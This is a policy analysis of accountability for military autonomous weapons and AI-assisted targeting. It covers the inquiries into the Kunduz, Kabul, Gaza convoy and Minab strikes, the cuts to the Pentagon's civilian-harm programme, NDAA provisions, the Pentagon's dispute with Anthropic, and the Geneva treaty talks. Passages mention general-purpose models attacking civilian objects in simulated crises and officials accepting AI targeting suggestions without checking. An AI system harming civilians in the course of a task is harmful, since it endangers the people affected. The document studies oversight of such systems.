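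The comparison with aviation is imperfect because pilots who hide a hazard may die of it, whereas a drone crew is usually far away and the people at risk are strangers. The military therefore can't rely on goodwill alone, and the amnesty has to stop where a civilian has been hurt. The American services already address this problem for aircraft accidents, often by investigating them twice. A safety board can promise witnesses that their statements won't be used to discipline them, while a separate legal investigation collects its own evidence and can lead to punishment.

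Some concerns are about a superior's decision rather than a mistake, such as an engineer's belief that a general is fielding Lantern too early. American law forbids retaliation against service members who take such a complaint to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and another law protects contractors' employees. These protections seem weaker in practice. In Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), current and former defence officials would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation. The administration has also fired inspectors general, according to national security staff interviewed for Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026). An engineer would probably consider both facts when deciding whether to complain.

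### From first report to changed orders

A *first report* of harm may come from the crew, a hospital, a relative or a journalist. Under American policy, staff then carry out an *assessment* of whether the operation more likely than not harmed civilians. The assessment doesn't cover who was at fault, so it can be faster than an inquiry. But the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), found that the Joint Staff's instruction sets no minimum standards for these assessments, such as a list of questions to answer or sources to consult, so two commands could reach different conclusions about the same strike.

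A formal inquiry in the US Army usually follows Army Regulation 15-6. A commander appoints an investigating officer in writing and sets the questions. The officer must normally outrank anyone whose conduct is at issue. The officer collects documents and sworn statements, decides what is more likely than not to have happened, and makes recommendations. A military lawyer checks the report, and the commander can then accept, change or reject it.

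A weakness of this process is that the commander chooses the questions. If the commander asks only whether the crew followed the rules of engagement, the officer may correctly answer yes and never examine the software. For Lantern, the commander should also use the appointment letter to ask how the drone selected its target and whether its error rate matched the rate found in testing, and should give the officer a technical adviser. The officer can order a sergeant to hand over a notebook but has no such authority over a company, so the purchase contract must require the manufacturer to produce its records.

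*Discipline* is up to commanders, who can counsel people, reprimand them, remove them from their posts or impose minor punishments without a trial. Serious cases go to criminal investigators and possibly a court-martial, where the need to prove intent is often the obstacle to conviction.

*Payment* for war damage is usually voluntary. The United States has for decades made some form of amends in some cases, according to Lawfare, but has recently retreated from this practice. Such payments generally involve no admission of fault, so they can be made before the inquiry ends.

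*Changed orders* shouldn't wait for it either. If Lantern attacks a covered trailer on Monday, a commander can keep it away from farmland on Tuesday and tell every other unit with that version to do the same. The Joint Staff told the inspector general that its five-phase process for learning lessons can't go faster without losing quality. That pace may be right for doctrine, but it is much too slow for a fault that hundreds of drones share.

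### Kunduz, Kabul and the aid convoy

In three well-known strikes, people misidentified the target and a military then investigated itself. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports the death tolls in the two American cases.

| Strike | Killed | Time to main findings | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, October 2015 | At least 42 | About seven months | 16 people disciplined, no criminal charges |
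| Family home in Kabul, August 2021 | 10, including seven children | About two months | Nobody punished |
| World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza, April 2024 | 7 | Four days | Two officers dismissed, three commanders reprimanded |

At Kunduz, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital for about half an hour. Its crew were looking for a building the Taliban had seized, and had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites. After they moved away to avoid a missile, their targeting system directed them to an empty field, so they chose the nearest large building that fitted the description. The system later pointed to the correct building, but they kept the hospital as their target. Shortly before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had it on a no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match.

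The inquiry found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but not intentionally. Investigators could establish this because they could ask the crew why they had settled on that building. If software had chosen the building, investigators would have needed a record of the position error, the description the software was matching and the scores it gave both buildings. That record might have given them a firmer answer than the crew's memories allowed, but without it they would have known only that the aircraft hit the wrong place. The failure at headquarters would have been visible in either case, since it happened on the ground.

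Before the Kabul strike, Americans watched a white Toyota for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bomb. Zemari Ahmadi, the driver, worked for an aid organisation and had been loading water containers. The Pentagon defended the strike until reporters discredited its account. The Air Force's inspector general then found errors, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs), but no violation of law. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though the inspector general thought this was easy to miss at the time.

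That finding depended on stored video and on interviews about how the suspicion grew. If a drone had made the identification by itself, investigators would have needed its score at every stage of those eight hours. If the score had jumped when Ahmadi loaded the containers, they would have known which observation led to the error. They could not have learned this from a log that kept only the last frame and the final score.

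In Gaza, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen, one after another. The charity had agreed its movements with the military, but the people who directed the attack didn't receive that information and believed that Hamas gunmen were in the cars. The army's inquiry found serious breaches of procedure, and the army dismissed a major and a reserve colonel. If one autonomous drone had attacked all three cars, nobody would have decided separately to hit the second and third. The investigators would have had to ask when the crew last updated the no-strike map, who should have added the convoy to it, and who let the drone attack three times without a person approving each attack.

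The punishments depend much more on whether investigators found that someone had broken a rule than on how many people died. In Kabul, the inspector general accepted that people had made an honest and reasonable mistake under the standard they were given, so there was little to punish. With an autonomous weapon, most of the rules that a person can break apply before launch. If no rule requires anyone to update the map or sign for the error rate, an inquiry into a terrible strike may correctly find that everyone followed the rules.

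The right speed for a response is harder to judge. Four days was enough to remove two officers from their posts, which matters if they might direct another strike, but it is very little time to examine software. A hurried army may be tempted to investigate only the people nearest to the attack. A military could suspend those people at once and continue the technical inquiry.

### The school in Minab

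An American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so the public account rests on leaks, journalism and outside inquiries.

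The steps began in the normal order. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation followed, with interviews planned for everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike.

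The investigation then slowed down. In April, the findings went to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had put off a review of the intelligence. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on 3 November. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from Crust News, a small and openly partisan outlet, summarises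 that report and adds that the investigation had been nearly complete for months.

Complexity justifies taking time over an old database error, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't publish the basic facts in an interim report. An election doesn't justify any of the delay.

Reports of the cause are fairly consistent. According to Crust News's summary of a New York Times report, Central Command took the coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The entry treated the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, although a wall had separated the two for about a decade. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

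Accounts of AI's role in the strike conflict. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the operation blame people, not an algorithm. According to Bloomberg, the unpublished investigation lists overreliance on AI among the causes. These accounts may both be right, since people left the entry out of date and AI-supported targeting then helped the force strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many teams shared that work, but the pace would still have discouraged anyone from looking up one building.

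A Tomahawk missile, the type reportedly used at Minab, flies to a location that people have given it, so this wasn't an autonomous attack. If a drone had used the same database to search the area for a Guard compound, its flight log might have shown the right map, a high score and a hit inside the boundary, with no sign that the map itself contained an error. A log therefore also needs to record the source of each entry on the map or target list, who last checked it and when. The Decoder mentions another safeguard, an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag a suspected school for a person to examine.

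In September, one official body, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, as Crust News also reports. The mission said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department called its report not credible. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The Pentagon's own file would be the best evidence of who knew that the entry was wrong, and keeping it secret makes the UN's conclusion harder to confirm or rebut.

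### The American civilian harm programme

The Pentagon had been building an organisation to prevent and investigate strikes like these. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be completed by the end of September 2025. The plan placed specialists in the regional commands, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and called for much better mapping of where civilians were before an attack. Some of the staff acted as a "red team", arguing against proposed strikes to expose mistakes.

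By February 2025, according to the inspector general, the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four, though an appendix to the same report lists six as mostly completed and five as partly completed. The department had issued policies and hired people, but only a few commands had practised assessing civilian harm. The Army was developing a shared database of incidents, which was officially on track for October 2025 even though testers had found it unusable.

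Hegseth, who took office in January 2025, asked senior commanders how to shrink the programme. According to Defense One, nine chose the mildest of three options, a 65% cut in staff, and two rejected all three because they wanted to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The programme's staff fell by far more than 65%, from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command, which had 16 specialists and said it needed at least nine, had one when the war with Iran began.

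The inspector general found that, as of April 2026, Hegseth had announced no decision on proposals to cut or abolish the programme. Meanwhile, offices had stopped funding the database, reassigned staff and stopped holding the steering committee's meetings. As a result, the inspector general wrote, the department "may not comply" with a policy that federal law requires. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* describes the findings as outright violations, and an advocate at the Center for Civilians in Conflict told The Intercept (2026) much the same. The inspector general is more cautious, but also says that the department lacks some of the people and tools it needs to comply fully.

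Current and former officials told Allam that the full programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. That is plausible in general, but it is less clear that the programme would have saved the school at Minab, because the database entry had already been wrong for years when the programme was at full strength. Central Command's other 15 specialists might still have caught the error, since their job was to check for civilians near a target and a school is hard to miss in such a check.

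The Pentagon may now partly reverse the cuts. In December 2025, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the department didn't need a plan to ensure compliance. By April 2026, he was proposing to rebuild the programme with 70 full-time staff to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments. The regional commands could restore their teams, and the centre would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. At the end of August, WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still exploring this. In September, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a multinational group on protecting civilians that it had helped to found, according to Allam and Rose's *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026).

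The Pentagon still reports some civilian deaths. It acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that this count excludes everyone killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. A yearly total is useful to Congress but won't help an engineer find out why a weapon mistook one vehicle for another.

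Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work on civilian harm. Two dozen people with a large backlog could use the help. But if the assistant summarises an allegation and suggests that it isn't credible, the official who signs the assessment may be just as likely as Lantern's reviewer to agree without checking. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The military should test the assistant on old cases with known answers, and log what it suggested alongside what the official decided.

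## Who outside the chain of command can hold a military to its rules?

Outsiders can make little use of a record of how a drone selected its target unless they can force the military to release it. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings on the Minab school strike, and four months later the Pentagon still had not released them. Suppliers and other governments also have some power over a military that is reluctant to explain its actions, but only a legislature can write its rules and cut off its funding.

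### What Congress can demand

Congress puts many of its rules for the Pentagon in the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that nearly always passes. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes how lawmakers have used recent acts to learn more about Directive 3000.09. The latest addition requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the senior review in writing within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last.

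Basumallik and colleagues point out that this duty doesn't require anyone to tell Congress if a waiver lasts longer than estimated. If the Pentagon waived the review of Lantern, the imagined launcher-hunting drone, for an estimated six months but kept the waiver in place for three years, Congress might receive only the first notice.

These duties require the Pentagon to tell Congress what it has decided. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text for the fiscal 2027 act that would also limit what the Pentagon may decide. The table applies the text's main requirements, as listed by the Arms Control Association, to Lantern.

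| Requirement in the Senate text | What it could change for Lantern |
|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the weapon | Someone would have to justify the jamming mode, in which nobody can watch the drone |
| People can intervene or end an attack | The abort order would become a legal requirement |
| A fail-safe allows manual control | Designers would need a better answer to jamming than letting the drone carry on alone |
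| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | The display would have to show more than the label "launcher" |
| The military records target selection data and logic | Investigators could find out why a farm trailer looked like a launcher |
| The existing review becomes law, with criteria for testing | A defence secretary could no longer abolish the review by rewriting the directive |
| A repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Other units could learn about the trailer |

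The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology behind these weapons, and would ban outright only its use in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee took substantial parts of its text from the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot. The bill's design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and its duties to allow supervision and intervention apply only "when appropriate given system design". If the final law contains the same qualifiers, these duties will be weakest for drones that nobody can contact. A company could build a drone with no radio and then argue that supervision is inappropriate given its design. The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so it might comply under that wording.

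Kelly's rules on incidents are better. The military would have to report any case where a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed. A reviewer stopping Lantern from attacking a bus would count. The repository would be modeled on aviation safety reporting, and operators could raise concerns about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal.

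The Senate provision relies on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would stop a defence secretary from dropping it. That would be useful, but the phrase has never required a person to approve each attack. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) therefore overstate the provision's effect in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* when they write that it would effectively override the White House's June order by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain".

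The House Armed Services Committee's version was shorter. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomy, and the committee also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the updated policy would have to include procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. This may help accountability as much as the Senate's longer list, because an investigator who knows who was responsible for ending an attack can at least start by asking that person why it continued.

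Neither version is law. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the administration's lack of transparency. According to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026), a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July. The motion needed 60 votes to pass.

The latest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, calls it the final version, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version that day. The House text has sections on the Pentagon's test office and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. It is not yet clear whether the Senate's rules for autonomous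 weapons survived the negotiations, so anyone relying on them should first check the December text.

Even a rule written into law needs someone to enforce it. The Pentagon let its civilian harm programme shrink even though federal law requires the policy behind it. Victims can rarely enforce such a law themselves, because American courts usually leave military operations to Congress and the president. Congress's main tool is its control of funding. The Senate's June bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would restrict travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons for development. The restriction is a small penalty, but it falls on a particular official, who can usually end it by sending Congress what it asked for.

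### A smaller test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation works in the Pentagon but isn't part of the services that want the weapons. Congress created the post in 1983 because it didn't trust the services to judge their own equipment, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary.

The Senate text would make this office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. If the new duties also increased the number of systems it has to examine by half, it would have about 22% as much money for each one as it does now.

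Kelly's original bill would have relied on the office even more heavily. The director would have had to certify any weapon able to select and engage targets without human supervision before it entered service. Certification would have required an independent team to attack the weapon with jamming and false signals, and the director would have had to see new tests after any significant software update. Under these rules, a director who doesn't need the drone to succeed could have kept Lantern out of service.

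A bill that gives the office a veto should also fund the staff to carry it out, because a veto without staff could be worse than none. If certification took a year because six people were doing the work of thirty, commanders would have a good argument for waivers, and the director would be under pressure to certify weapons on weak evidence.

In a January strategy memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." That may be true of some weapons, but someone has to measure the risks of imperfect alignment before anyone can compare them with the risks of moving too slowly, which is a reason to want an independent tester now.

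### Who would oversee the Autonomous Warfare Command?

Hegseth proposed the command on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Its planners issued a memo on 30 November with their next deadlines. According to Vincent, they are to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. The approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and the mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, contains nothing about safety or civilians.

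The Senate committee had already proposed a similar command in June, called the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Its responsibilities would include training, doctrine and the use of the weapons in operations. According to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, its commander would also be the main authority for operational testing of these systems. If that is right, one officer could help develop Lantern, judge whether it works and send it into battle. The services also test their own weapons, but through agencies separate from the offices that develop them. The new command would need at least the same separation, and the test office would need the right to repeat the command's tests.

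Civilian oversight is a harder problem. A combatant commander answers to the president through the defence secretary. An army general who buys equipment also answers to the secretary of the army, a civilian whom the Senate has confirmed and can question. Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment, has an assistant secretary of defence in a comparable role. The publicly known plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command don't include such an official. Without one, the only civilians above the commander would be Hegseth and the president, who don't have time to read test results.

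Congress has a good opportunity to fix this, because a new unified combatant command needs congressional authorisation. Congress could make the command's buying powers conditional on a civilian overseer and on access for the test office. The Senate could also ask the nominee at a confirmation hearing how many weapons the command expects to send through senior review.

The opportunity may not last. The planners wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth couldn't create a full combatant command this way, but he could give an existing organisation much of the work. Congress would then have to impose oversight on an organisation that was already buying drones.

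### When a supplier sets the limits

In July 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two later clashed over how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic wanted a promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

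Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from an appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

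Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the law. The court did not decide whether the limits were wise. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

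Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly after Anthropic refused. OpenAI says the department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This restriction seems to add little to the department's own rules, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each attack and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

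One argument against letting companies limit how the military uses their models is that voters can remove a president or a senator but not a chief executive. If every supplier added its own conditions, a commander might also have to check which company's model was in each drone to know what orders the drone could carry out. A company with different politics could forbid uses that most people would support.

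There is also a practical worry that a supplier may refuse the military in the middle of a war. According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, Hegseth's central point is that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes similar fears about missile defence by subscription, in which companies would own the system and could shut it off or restrict it.

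A company can restrict the use of its model through contract terms that both sides know in advance, without being able to switch the model off during a battle. The Pentagon could insist on a version that the supplier can't alter remotely and still agree not to put it in a fully autonomous weapon. It could plan around that limit as it plans around an aircraft's maximum speed. But the two sides would still dispute what "fully autonomous" covers, and a commander under attack couldn't wait for lawyers to settle the question.

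One argument for letting companies limit how militaries use their models is that a company that has trained a model usually knows more than its customers about how it fails. In the simulated crises described earlier, every general-purpose model attacked some civilian objects, and a company that expects such failures has a good reason to rule out a use. Few people would criticise a maker of helicopter parts for refusing to certify a part for a load that might break it. But this argument supports a limit only until the model is reliable enough, and by then a military that has run its own tests may know more about the model's reliability than the company does.

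A second argument is that "any lawful use" offers little protection where few laws apply. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and Congress has mostly asked for reports about them. Until that changes, a contract may be the only binding restriction that the Pentagon can't cancel by rewriting its own policy. People who build a technology may also decline to sell it for purposes they think are wrong, and a government that finds the terms unacceptable can buy from someone else. The Pentagon's designation goes further by restricting defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department. Other suppliers may now hesitate to tell the Pentagon that a product isn't ready.

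In practice, a supplier's limits are narrow and easy to lose. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that the American military used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The war began the day after Hegseth's deadline, while Claude was still in the Pentagon's systems. A ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that suggests targets to people, so this use could have gone ahead even if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms. The company also can't easily check what happens on a classified network, so its limits depend largely on the customer's honesty. The customer can also look for another supplier.

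### Voluntary promises between states

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Endorsing states promise to review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, train people to avoid automation bias, and test systems throughout their life cycles. They also promise to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

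Most of this resembles American policy, so the United States would have to change little to follow it. A smaller military with no review process may have to do more, but the declaration gives it a list of what to build. The declaration isn't legally binding, however, and has no inspections or penalties. If one of its supporters bought Lantern and never tested it on farm vehicles, the others could complain only if they found out.

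A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, has lost support. About 60 states backed the documents from the first two, in the Netherlands in 2023 and South Korea in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a list of principles. Neither the United States nor China endorsed them, although the United States had supported both earlier documents and China the first. The principles were voluntary, so fear of a binding treaty can't fully explain their refusal.

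### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto.

In September 2026, an expert group met in Geneva to finish a report on possible rules for autonomous weapons. According to anonymous sources cited by the Washington Post, American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text in private during the last 15 hours. Each of the two delegations reportedly had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller ones struggled to keep up. The final text no longer required weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. It also omitted provisions on ethical considerations and on human review before attacks on AI-selected targets.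 The American and Russian foreign ministries and the UN did not answer the newspaper's questions.

The Post noted that the deleted clauses resemble the Pentagon's own 2023 rules. The clause on human review was stricter than those rules, so American diplomats had an understandable reason to resist it. Their objection to the clause on reliability is harder to explain, since the rules already require reliability tests. They may have feared that a sensible phrase in a report would become a legal obligation in a later treaty. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch argues that the United States prefers voluntary guidelines whenever it wants to preserve a military advantage.

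The convention's members met again in November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), by a critic of the outcome, follows the wording through the final days.

| When | Proposed task | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority backed this |
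| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mainly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | It no longer had to be a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Its legal force was open |
| About 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and the prohibitions had gone |

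Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. The word matters because states that agree to negotiate a protocol have already agreed on what they are trying to produce, while states that agree to "elaborate" an instrument can work on a text for two years and then decide that it should be voluntary. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding.

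According to Jurist, the United States prefers voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, while Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Jurist also reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a binding protocol, arguing that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support negotiating a binding instrument or are open to it.

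China has for years supported a ban on what it calls unacceptable autonomous weapons, but defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it listed their features as lethality, no human involvement throughout the process, no way to stop them once started, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn and expand their own functions beyond human expectations. Lantern has a time limit and can't rewrite its own software, so it would probably fall outside such a ban. Almost every autonomous weapon now in use probably would too, so China can support the ban without giving up much.

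Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", given that the consensus rule made a treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules. Thöni has a point, because the group now has a fixed period to write a text. But the states that removed "predictable and reliable" in September can block it again in 2028.

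The supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, as other states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither and would probably stay out of this one too, but it would still bind its members, some of whom fight alongside the United States. The cluster munitions treaty forbids members to help anyone use the banned weapons, though it lets them take part in joint operations with states outside it. Under a similar rule, an ally would have to ask what an American drone could do before letting it take off from the ally's territory.

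## Does accountability earn a military a better reputation, and what is that worth?

An ally deciding whether to let an American drone take off from its territory can't easily test the software, so it will probably look at what the United States did after earlier mistakes. A military's *strategic reputation* is what governments, publics and enemies expect of it based on its record, insofar as those expectations affect what it can achieve. If accountability improves that reputation, a military has a selfish reason to test its weapons properly and admit bad strikes, even when nobody forces it to.

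The argument that accountability helps a military through its reputation has three steps. Outsiders notice that the military answers for what its weapons do. They come to expect better conduct from it. Those expectations make its work easier, because voters back its operations, allies lend it bases and intelligence, local people are less hostile, companies are willing to supply it, and other states take its proposals for rules seriously. The argument needs all three steps. If each held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold only about a third of the time.

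Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, made this argument briefly in 2023 when she announced the Department of Defense's new Directive 3000.09. She said it would help keep the United States the world leader in safety as well as in new weapons, but she didn't explain what leading in safety would be worth. Some officers have been more specific. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes there because, he argued, killing civilians could lose the war even if every strike hit its target.

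Bell draws a similar lesson from the First World War. Germany, under a British blockade, began sinking merchant ships without warning in February 1915, though naval rules required a warship to get the crew to safety first. In May a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,100 civilians, and much of the world condemned the attack. Germany limited such attacks for a while but resumed them in 1917, which helped bring the United States into the war against it.

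A reputation for ruthlessness clearly hurt Germany badly, although Germany's offer of an alliance to Mexico also angered Americans. But the story is weaker evidence that a military benefits from answering for its mistakes. In the Second World War, American submarines also sank Japanese merchant ships without warning, and no ally left the war over it. Bell attributes this to people seeing the American campaign as more closely tied to military aims. It probably also helped that the United States was winning and that its allies needed it.

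### What can outsiders see?

A review can't improve a military's reputation if nobody outside the military knows about it. Most of the measures that restrain an autonomous weapon are secret, and some of the public ones are easy to fake.

| Measure | What outsiders can see | How easy it is to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The whole text | Very easy, since writing it costs almost nothing |
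| Weapons review and senior review | Usually nothing, or yearly totals at best | Easy, unless someone independent checks the totals |
| Rules of engagement | Very little, except for allies in the same operation | Easy towards the public, harder towards those allies |
| Intervention points | A demonstration | Fairly easy, because crews may use the weapon differently in combat |
| Flight logs | Nothing, unless the military releases them | Hard, if an outside body already holds the hashes |
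| Casualty reports | The date, place and death toll of each strike | Hard, because relatives and journalists keep their own lists |
| Inquiries and punishments | The findings and the penalties | Fairly hard, though an inquiry can avoid the important questions |
| Payments to victims | Whether the family received the money | Very hard |
| Staff and budget for civilian protection | Budget documents and job cuts | Hard to hide for long |

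Outsiders therefore see more of what a military does after a bad strike than before one, so a military that cared only about its image would spend too much on inquiries. Testing Lantern on farm trailers would probably save more lives than an excellent inquiry into why it hit one.

Secrecy doesn't have to be total, though. The Pentagon could show Lantern's test results to an ally in confidence before asking to base the drone in that country. Publishing a yearly count of approvals and refusals would also help, especially if some requests had been refused.

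Published rules can also mislead outsiders about what a military is doing. Someone who read only the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm would not have known about the later staff cuts. But the plan helped outsiders find out that something had gone wrong, because the inspector general could compare what the department was doing with each objective it had promised to meet.

A published rule is worth something even if the people who wrote it didn't mean it, provided inspectors and journalists are free to check whether the military follows it. Russia told other states in 2018 that it did not doubt the need for human control, but inspectors and journalists there are mostly not free to check.

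### Do others judge a country by its record?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a country's past behaviour changes what others expect of it. Most of that argument is about resolve, meaning willingness to fight, rather than care for civilians.

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer doubts that reputations form easily. He argues that governments attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. If an enemy stands firm, they conclude that it is stubborn, but if it backs down, they conclude that it had no choice this time, so it doesn't get a reputation for weakness.

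Daryl Press reaches a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), which examines how leaders judged their opponents' threats in crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War, including those over Berlin and Cuba. These leaders paid attention to an opponent's present power and interests, and gave little weight to whether it had kept its word before.

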